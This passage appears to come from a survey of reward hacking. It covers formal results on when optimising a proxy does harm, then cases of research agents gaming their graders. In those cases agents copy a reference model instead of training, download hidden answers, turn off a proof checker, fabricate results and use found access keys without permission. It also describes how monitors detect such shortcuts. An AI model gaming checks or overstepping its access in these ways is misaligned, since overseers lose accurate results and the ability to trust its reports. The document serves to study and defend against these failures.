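But they had not written down every limit. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, described an early success in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again.

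The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still controlled the plasma. Penalizing strain instead would have required a good estimate of the strain from each action. Removing the coils was simpler, but it also ruled out harmless uses of them. A minimal reward is therefore safe only if something else, such as limits on the available actions, enforces the constraints it leaves out.

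### Telling a welcome surprise from a shortcut

AlphaGo's surprising Move 37 against Lee Sedol also broke a convention. Go players learn to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Staff watching in DeepMind's London office were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would unfold. Go players now study such moves, and Dharna and colleagues cite research finding that human play has improved as a result.

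The tokamak controller and AlphaGo both succeeded in the real setting with a strategy that experts would have rejected. Go players followed their convention because they thought it helped them win, so a win was a good reason to abandon it. The engineers' convention protected the machine, which the reward did not measure, so they should not have abandoned it just because the plasma was stable.

This suggests testing a solution by asking whether it works in the conditions where people would use it, and whether the people who set the task would keep it once they knew how it worked.

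| Solution | Works where people would use it? | Would they keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes |
| Tokamak coils | Yes | No, because of the strain |
| StarCraft units out of bounds | No, it needs the built-in player | No |
| Evolved radio | No, it needs a nearby PC | As a sensor, but not as an oscillator |
| Box surfing | No, real boxes don't move this way | As a new strategy, but not as realistic tool use |
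| Sliding on the hips | Unknown, it was only simulated | As a new way of moving, but not as walking |

The answer to the second question depends on people's purposes, so three of the answers are mixed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know how well a learning algorithm maximises reward can see it as a good sign when the algorithm finds a loophole.

The test also requires someone to find out how the solution works. The StarCraft team had to watch the battles, and Bird and Layzell could not fully explain even their genuine oscillators. When they simulated the circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected, it did not oscillate. As agents produce more solutions and more complicated ones, people will be able to check a smaller share of them this way.

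Even a correct answer can come too late. In the tokamak case, the physicists objected only after the strain had occurred, and they could object only because they knew what the coils could tolerate. With a less familiar machine, the designers might have approved the strategy and discovered the damage later.

### Whether the four variants cover these cases

Most of these failures fit the extremal variant of Goodhart's Law. For example, a hider that stays out of sight has usually hidden well, but not if it does so by running across an endless floor behind a wall.

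The StarCraft case fits both the extremal and the causal variants. The failure occurred only outside the normal area of play, and the built-in player, as well as the agents' skill, could cause a victory. The evolved radio also fits both. Fifty steady cycles are good evidence of a working oscillator in ordinary circuits but not in circuits that act as aerials, and the radio waves were another cause of a steady reading. The causal description suggests removing the other cause, by blocking the built-in player or shielding the circuit, while the extremal one suggests checking the measure on more unusual candidates.

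The tokamak is harder to classify because its reward never measured strain. When engineers designed the controllers, a stable plasma presumably came with tolerable strain, since the engineers cared about both. Training replaced the engineers and removed that shared cause, so the causal variant fits reasonably well.

The hip-sliding humanoid does not clearly fit any of the four. Its foot-contact measure was accurate, and the researchers had asked for every value of it, but they wrongly believed that zero was impossible.

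## When optimising a proxy does harm: the formal results

The four variants describe ways proxies fail, but not which proxies are safe to optimise. Several researchers have approached this question mathematically, by defining a safe proxy and working out how far an unsafe one can be optimised before it does harm.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a very strict definition of safety. Write J_proxy(π) for the average total proxy reward of an agent that follows policy π, and J_true(π) for its average total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent could adopt two policies, π and π′, such that:

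J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 and the other two together are worth 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Because it leaves out only one room, a plan that cleans more of the rewarded rooms never cleans fewer rooms in total.

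The second proxy, which was safe before, becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the attic 40 percent of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4.

A stochastic policy gives each action a probability in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adopt any such policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

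The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state (with later visits discounted). Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit frequencies, and each reward is a direction in which value rises fastest. Let p and r be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the proxy and the true reward, with an angle θ between them. A step of p − r changes the two values by:

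proxy: p · (p − r) = 1 − cos θ

true reward: r · (p − r) = −(1 − cos θ)

Unless θ is zero, this step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step is possible wherever the agent's policies surround a point. This condition holds for the set of all stochastic policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Ignoring bad or very random policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

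The exception is an agent with a finite number of policies, such as the cleaning robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without being constant. They find one by rotating the true reward's direction until two policies of unequal value tie, stopping before any pair reverses order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if all the policies lie on one line, because rotation then ties either none of them or all of them. Even where the theorem holds, it gives designers no reason to think their existing proxy is unhackable.

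These results do not show how likely harm is. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every reversal, however small, including those between policies that training would never find. If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change by neglecting the dishes, its reward would count as hackable, but no one expects the robot to discover this while learning to wash dishes.

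### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion, that optimisation is bound to do harm eventually. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and the proxy depends on only some of them. They assume that:

- people are better off with more of any attribute;
- all the attributes draw on shared resources, so lowering one makes room to raise another;
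- each attribute has a minimum;
- the agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards.

The main example is a content recommendation system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Two are enough to show the effect. Let A be revenue, which cannot be negative, and W well-being. The resource limit is A² + W ≤ 10, people's utility is 4A + W, and the proxy is A alone. At the resource limit, each extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the one before.

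| Revenue A | Well-being W | Utility 4A + W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3.16 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 4 | −6 | 10 |
| 10 | −90 | −50 |

Utility rises until A = 2 and then falls. How far it falls depends on how low well-being (W) can go. If well-being cannot go below 0, the agent ends with a utility of 12.6, below the peak but above the 10 it started with. If well-being can fall to −90, the agent ends with a utility of −50.

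Loosely stated, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They link the first condition to diminishing returns, where a trade that is worthwhile at first stops being so.

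Leaving well-being out of the proxy does harm only if raising revenue uses up resources that well-being depends on, and only if the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can keep gaining utility by revising the proxy at regular intervals to reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, revenue adds 4/(2A) per unit and well-being adds 1, so the designer would stop rewarding revenue at A = 2. But the designer has to know these figures for every attribute, including those that were too hard to put into the proxy. The agent must also not waste resources, and must change the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

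### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point using the same space of visit frequencies. The points an agent can reach form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that takes the steepest route up the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then has to move along that face. The true reward may then fall, even though it rose before.

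For example, suppose the achievable outcomes are the points in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 0). The true reward is the y-coordinate, so the best outcome is (3, 3). The agent starts at (0, 0).

If the proxy is 4x + y, the agent moves in the direction (4, 1) and hits the right-hand side at about (3.69, 0.92). The true reward has risen from 0 to 0.92. From here, sliding down towards (4, 0) adds 1 to x for every 3 it takes from y, which raises the proxy by 4 − 3 = 1. The agent therefore slides to (4, 0), which raises the proxy only from 15.7 to 16 and returns the true reward to 0.

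If the proxy is 2x + y, the agent hits the same side at about (3.43, 1.71). Sliding down would now change the proxy by 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent slides up and finishes at (3, 3), the true optimum. The proxy 3x + y is the boundary between the two cases, because it gives every point on that side the same score. A slight change in the weights across this boundary switches the final outcome from the best possible to the worst.

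To see how often such declines happen, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Declines were less common when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. Drops of any size counted, and the percentage depends on how the rewards were mixed, so it is not an estimate for proxies that people design.

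### Stopping before the decline

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose a designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the optimiser is about to take a step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the step, at an angle of θ + φ to it. The step lowers the true reward if θ + φ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The designer should therefore stop as soon as:

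proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain

Distance here is measured in the space of visit frequencies. Along a steepest route, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once a step fails the test, later steps fail too. The stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the route.

In the triangle, the angle between 4x + y and y is 76 degrees and the steepest possible gain is √17, or about 4.1. The rule stops the agent when its gain drops below 4.0. Sliding along the side gains only 0.3, so the agent stops where it hits the side and keeps a true reward of 0.92. With the proxy 2x + y, the threshold is 2.0 and the slide again gains 0.3, so the agent stops at a true reward of 1.71, although continuing would have raised it to 3. The rule stops the agent here because it has to prevent harm under every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy,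 and the second slide would have lowered some of those rewards.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but its caution again sacrificed reward, between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a good estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than the designer thinks, the agent may do as badly as it would with no rule.

### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

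Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) represent this familiar behaviour with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that this policy visits. They call such a proxy hackable if optimising it fully leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues', since it excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies and ignores reversals that leave the agent better off than under the base policy.

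In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp stood still.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then:

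true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits particular states and actions. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's frequency, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

The proof starts from the fact that, in these units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², so any proxy gain beyond √(1 − r²) × √χ² must come from the true reward. The result requires that the new policy only does things the base policy has some chance of doing. A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed.

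Developers more often limit how much a policy's choice of *actions* can change in each state. This can fail over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward. Their experiments compared the two kinds of limit, and the table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

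| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with χ² limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² limit on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose simulation, limiting what the policy visits recovered most of the possible improvement, while limiting its actions recovered none. In the traffic simulation, the advantage was small, and a version that limited only the states visited did worse (−2.18) than limiting actions. These results use the best strength for each limit, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble finding. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or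 use tools.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that proxies corrected by its method are not hackable under it. Under the stricter definition, a comparable result would require the corrected proxy to rank every policy correctly.

### Distance and the location of errors

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks whether methods that move a language model further from its starting point are more open to reward hacking. The paper compares training, best-of-n selection and rewriting the model's instructions. Its main bound concerns the *proxy gap*, the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. If the proxy's errors on individual outputs all lie within a range of width M, then moving a KL divergence d from the starting model changes the gap by at most:

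M × √(d/2)

At d = 0.02, the bound is a tenth of M. The gap can never change by more than M, so the bound is useless once d reaches 2, which can happen when picking the best of only 20 answers.

Wahi also proves that if one method can produce every policy that another can, the first method's largest possible gap is at least as large as the second's. This doesn't mean that the more flexible method will find the worst policy, or that a policy further away is worse. An example with five outputs shows that the location of the errors matters a lot. In this example, the starting model's average true value is 0.31.

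One proxy scores two rare, poor outputs too highly. As n grows, best-of-n selection on this proxy first raises the true value to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10, the same rise and fall as in Gans's three-output example. A simple model of instruction rewriting, with a limit on how much it can change, ends at a true value of 0.60 because it cannot concentrate its outputs on the worst one.

The other proxy overrates a worthless output that is also the most common one. With this proxy, selection lowers the true value from the start, and the limited method ends at 0.04. Staying close to the starting model helps little when that model already produces the overrated output often.

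Laidlaw and colleagues' condition separates these two cases. Under the starting model, the first proxy has a correlation of 0.93 with the true value, so it would have looked excellent in a check on ordinary outputs. The same check would have shown that the second was a poor proxy, because its correlation is about −0.43.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an extremely capable agent's objective must contain to be safe. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences is useless but mostly harmless. If it controlled a humanoid robot, for example, the robot would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent agent that maximises a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be far worse. They call performance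 catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two agents, so a catastrophe is always worse than what the useless agent would produce.

Their theorem puts a minimum on the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is a KL divergence that roughly reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and it grows as the safety threshold rises further above what random objectives achieve. The factor 1/a appears because the agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

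The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that this objective depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy. The true reward must be unrelated to which outcomes are achievable, and the true values of different outcomes must be independent, so that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

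Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete record of what the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion is sensitive to these guesses. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a figure of 0.001 for random objectives and a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any given outcome, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is not prohibitive.

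Independence is the least realistic premise, since people's judgements about one outcome usually apply to many similar ones. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The chance a is now the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that a could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. That seems plausible for narrow groups. But a broad group, such as all the futures in which a power grid keeps running safely, contains so many different outcomes that a capable agent could almost certainly reach one of them, so the bound would be small.

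They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy with a suitably weak optimiser does better than the useless agent, as long as some of the policies that look equally good in advance are actually better than others. This agrees with the triangle and the revenue example, where moderate optimisation helped and only further optimisation did harm.

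### Whether worst-case results matter for a well-built proxy

One objection to these results is that careful designers don't use worst-case proxies. This objection is largely right about the theorem on hackable rewards, which doesn't distinguish a trivial reversal from a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. About 80 percent of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no decline, even though many of their proxies were mixed with a random reward.

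*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that ignoring small reversals makes safety achievable for simulators and learned world models. As with rewards, any imperfect model reverses the order of some policies, unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value. But suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most δ (in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any event). Then no policy can be better than another by more than ε in the model but worse by more than ε in reality, as long as the agent plans over fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, this allows about 100 steps, and the tolerated reversal is 1 percent of the maximum total reward of 100. Planning ten times as far with the same ε requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

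The objection is weaker when a designer has to show that a proxy is good enough. Designers usually do this by showing that the proxy correlates with the true objective in ordinary behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can be used to calculate how much optimisation that correlation justifies. In best-of-n selection with normally distributed proxy scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With 100 answers, the proxy gain is 2.5 standard deviations and √χ² is 7.0, so the bound guarantees an improvement on the true objective over a single answer only if the correlation is above 0.93. With 10,000 answers, it must be above 0.998.

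A proxy with a lower correlation may still be safe, because the bound covers the most damaging errors possible at that correlation. Checking whether it is safe requires evidence about the outputs that optimisation favours, which are rare in ordinary behaviour. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend checking a policy trained on a learned reward before deployment. They also list alternatives to maximising a reward, including imitation learning and quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options.

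## Research agents that can see how they are scored

A *research agent* is a language-model agent that writes code and runs experiments to improve a stated research metric, such as a model's accuracy or a program's speed. It gets a command line and a folder of code and data. It edits the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and tries again, sometimes for days. At the end, a *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person, turns the agent's work into a score. The agent usually has a lot of information about how the grader computes that score.

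*BAITBENCH* (2026) describes two popular set-ups of this kind. In *PostTrainBench*, a benchmark by Rank and colleagues (2026), the agent receives a small language model that has only learned to continue text, and has to train it to do well on a test such as AIME, a mathematics competition. The workspace contains little more than a list of rules and the file that scores the model on the test set. In autoresearch, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, the agent gets ready-made scripts and tries to improve how a small language model learns from scratch. In both cases the score is an *exposed metric*, a proxy that the agent can see, infer or query while it works.

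### Why a hidden test set is not enough

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, write an agent's reward as:

R = V(env_T)

Here env_T is the state of the agent's workspace when it stops, and V is the grader. The full record of the run, called the *trajectory*, also contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and the terminal output, but the formula doesn't include these. An honest run and a dishonest run therefore earn the same reward if they leave the same files.

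*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of a task that involved working out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. One agent wrote a program that did this from the files it had been given. The other found the task's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both passed, and the submitted files alone could not have shown which agent had done the work.

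Scoring the agent on data it cannot reach prevents it from copying the answers, but it can still read or guess the scoring rule. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent used the fact that the test set contained equal numbers of each class to force its predictions into the same proportions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 500 of them positive. A classifier labels 700 items positive and gets 490 of those right, so its accuracy is 78 percent. The agent then keeps only the 500 most confident positive labels. If 420 of these are right, accuracy rises to 84 percent, although the classifier itself has not changed. Someone who applies the same top-500 rule to data with only 100 positives in every 1,000 items will get at least 400 false alarms per 1,000, so accuracy cannot exceed 60 percent.

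Scoring the agent on a second hidden test with the same class balance would confirm the 84 percent, because this error recurs on every retest. To expose this shortcut, the designers would need a *hidden score*, which is a measure kept from the agent and used to check the exposed metric. The hidden score would have to differ from the exposed metric in more than its test items. Using a test with a different class balance would be enough.

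The agent's own submission can also change what the grader does. In another case from Zheng and colleagues, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The grader rebuilt the project in a clean, separate environment, but the agent's proof file contained a setting that turned off Lean's central check, so the grader gave full marks to an invalid proof.

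### A training script that did no training

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, encountered early versions of the problem in two of its systems. Its AI Scientist (2024) runs experiments and writes papers about them. When an experiment was too slow, the system sometimes tried to extend its own time limit instead of making the experiment faster. Its AI CUDA Engineer (2025) wrote code for graphics processors and appeared to achieve large speed-ups, but some of its programs had exploited a flaw that let them avoid the correctness check.

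METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often took shortcuts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In the most affected task, agents had to speed up a script that trains a language model. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, so lower is better. To stop agents from saving time by training badly, the grader compares the new model's weights with those of a reference model trained by the original script. It adds up the absolute differences and accepts the solution only if the total is below 5.3.

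The agent could access the reference model. A script that copies this model runs in almost no time and produces a model with zero difference from the reference, which honest retraining is unlikely to match. A script that did no training therefore got the best possible result on the condition that was supposed to guarantee real training.

METR found shortcuts in nearly every run of this task. It then tried five wordings of the prompt, and o3 still took shortcuts in 70 to 95 percent of runs.

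An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, ran the same task ten times with o3, and a language model judging the transcripts marked all ten runs as violations. Some of o3's visible reasoning included the observation that scoring did not require real training. Adding a sentence that told o3 to train its own model and not copy the reference did not help, nor did making the whole prompt longer and clearer.

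A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced violations to three in ten. A drop this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 if the warning had no effect, though the experimenter had tried other wordings first. When the prompt instead presented the task as a favour for a colleague going to lunch, o3 went back to taking shortcuts. The experimenter had checked the judge on only a few examples, so the exact counts are uncertain.

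The agents were probably not confused about the task, because stating the rule directly made no difference but a penalty did. However, one task with such an easy shortcut is weak evidence of how often research agents cheat in general.

### Eight kinds of shortcut

Li and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, built HackBench to test whether language models can find shortcuts in the records of research agents. They sort the shortcuts into eight kinds:

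| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Creates fake results | Writes result files that report a perfect retrieval score |
| Grader hijack | Alters the scoring code | Edits the grader to keep the best seed instead of the average |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data | Adds the test set to the training data, repeating it up to ten times |
| Omission | Leaves out unfavourable results | Reports the best checkpoint instead of the required final one |
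| Synthetic substitution | Swaps in something easier | Replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | Submits trivial or recycled output | Repackages predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known features of the test data | Forces predictions to match the known class balance |
| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the score counts | Returns dummy text during a speed test, raising output from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

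Several of these need no access to the grader. Omission is the selection of lucky seeds and checkpoints described earlier, but here the task forbids it. The dummy text works because the score counts tokens per second, on the assumption that the tokens are useful.

The trajectories came from GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. In preliminary experiments, the agents rarely took shortcuts when the instructions explicitly prohibited them, and the shortcuts they did take were of only a few kinds. This is very different from METR's experience with o3. The models were newer and the tasks were different, so it is unclear which explains the contrast.

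Because natural cases were scarce, Li and colleagues created most of theirs. They had GLM-5.2 edit a real trajectory, inserting commands that carried out one kind of shortcut and changing any later terminal output those commands would have affected. Two other models audited the result, and people settled the models' disagreements. Of the 169 cases in HackBench, 128 are synthetic and 41 are natural.

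The shortcuts are hard to spot because the records are long. The median trajectory has 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands is one. A few trajectories have far more, up to 383.

A monitor has to list the offending commands. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are offending, and recall is the share of offending commands that the monitor flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a trajectory has one offending command and a monitor flags it and two others, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 100.

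The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged an F1 of 64.88, with a precision of 69.68 and a recall of 72.64. Meta's Muse Wonder came second with 61.47, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53.

Exact localisation is a demanding standard, because a monitor scores zero if it recognises the shortcut but flags the preceding command. These figures therefore probably understate how often the models detected a problem. In other respects the test may be too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates for the natural cases, so any shortcut it missed is absent from the benchmark. All 169 trajectories also contain a shortcut, so HackBench doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest run by mistake. That rate matters a great deal if most runs are honest.

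### How often agents cheat

Zheng and colleagues report that human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 trajectories they examined, or 69 percent. The shortcuts usually appeared partway through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work.

But the 456 trajectories were selected for study from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks, and they include exploits that someone deliberately elicited as well as ones that occurred naturally. If the 314 were the only cases among those runs, the rate would be about 1 percent. The true rate could be well above that, and it can't be estimated from the 69 percent.

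The collection is more useful for showing what information a monitor needs. Zheng and colleagues' software records events outside the agent's transcript, such as which files the grader received and where the reward came from. It was 96 percent accurate at judging whether an agent had used a shortcut, compared with 36 percent for a detector that read only transcripts. HackBench's monitors also had only transcripts.

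Zheng and colleagues also distinguish a task that can be exploited from a run that exploits it. The telecom task had a serious flaw, but the agent that built its own program didn't exploit it. Throwing out every score on a flawed task would discard results from runs like this one. The researchers found that running the grader in a separate environment prevents most of the ways agents interfere with it. This separation doesn't help when the grader gives credit for work it failed to check, or when its criterion is too weak for the task.

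### When a shortcut beats honest work

In *PostTrainBench*, the best agent averaged 27.9 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the official versions of the same models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions. Submitting a downloaded official version would therefore nearly double the best agent's score, and some agents did this. Others trained on the test set, or made unauthorised use of access keys they had found to generate training data from other models.

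The downloaded model can answer the questions, so the score accurately measures that model's ability. But it no longer measures whether the agent can train a model, which is what the benchmark's designers wanted to know. Agents can do impressive work on parts of this task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small model to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for the official version. However, anyone who sees a result like that now has to ask how the agent obtained it.

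The *PostTrainBench* team re-audited its leaderboard in July 2026. Li and colleagues report that it did so after agents had built training data around held-out test items, trained on outside models' outputs, and submitted official checkpoints instead of the assigned one. *BAITBENCH* notes that some rules in the agents' prompt are so specific that they look like responses to earlier cheating.

### Telling brittle gains from real ones

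Cases like these are clear once someone reads the record, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced harder ones. Contestants use eight H100 processors to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR classified all of them and judged that the four credited to AI agents were real improvements, though none was a deep idea. One of those agents found that the training code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

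METR (2026) then ran agents on the speedrun itself, with up to $10,000 per run. METR had to rebuild early versions of the task because the agents tried to cheat. In the final version, the agent can edit only one file. A protected program keeps the time and checks at the start that the model is untrained, so the agent cannot use one trained in advance. The agent's model must return its raw predictions, and protected code computes the loss from them, which stops the agent from reporting a false loss.

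These protections cannot stop noise from misleading agents. METR took every solution reported as an improvement and re-ran it at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, as expected when an agent keeps the best-looking of several noisy results. The real gains were about 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1 percent for GPT-5.5.

Re-running a solution shows that it works, but not that it is worth having. METR therefore asked the contest's maintainer to review each change. These are some of the verdicts, with the speed-ups estimated before METR re-ran the final solutions:

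| Change | Agent | Speed-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten training and give the long-text stage a larger share | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Load the training data more efficiently | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept, good |
| Look back over less text in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Train past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
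| Stop updating part of the network when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

The rejected changes depend on the target loss being 3.28. Outside the contest, nobody needs a model with exactly that loss. The contest is useful because methods that reach the target quickly may also speed up other training, as its best-known invention, the Muon optimiser, has done. Freezing part of the network just before the end of the run saves time here, but it relies on knowing when the model will reach the target.

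METR regards these changes as a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer was less critical and thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but tuned too closely to this target. About 70 percent of the agents' ideas were acceptable, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Even the acceptable ideas were mostly small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models.

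In a similar contest for image classifiers, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* measured each solution over 200 runs, so luck played little part. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also made real gains, but most of the improvement came from shortening a training schedule that had some slack, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. This is little evidence of an agent's ability to find new methods.

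### Agents that knew the rules and followed them

Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run research agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by two coding agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were working on, but sometimes because the agents had broken the contest's rules.

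Prime Intellect tightened the scoring for a larger experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covered 153 runs by 18 models. Agents in earlier runs had, among other things, abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. In the new experiment, an agent that claimed a record had to train its recipe eight times, on seeds it could not change. A program the agent could not edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. With that margin, a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in 1,000 tries.

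Fixed seeds stop an agent from rerunning the same recipe until it gets a lucky result, but the agent can still try many slightly different recipes, each with a new chance of getting lucky. If an agent tested 200 recipes that were all exactly on the target, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 percent. At eight training runs per claim, though, cheating this way would take 1,600 training runs.

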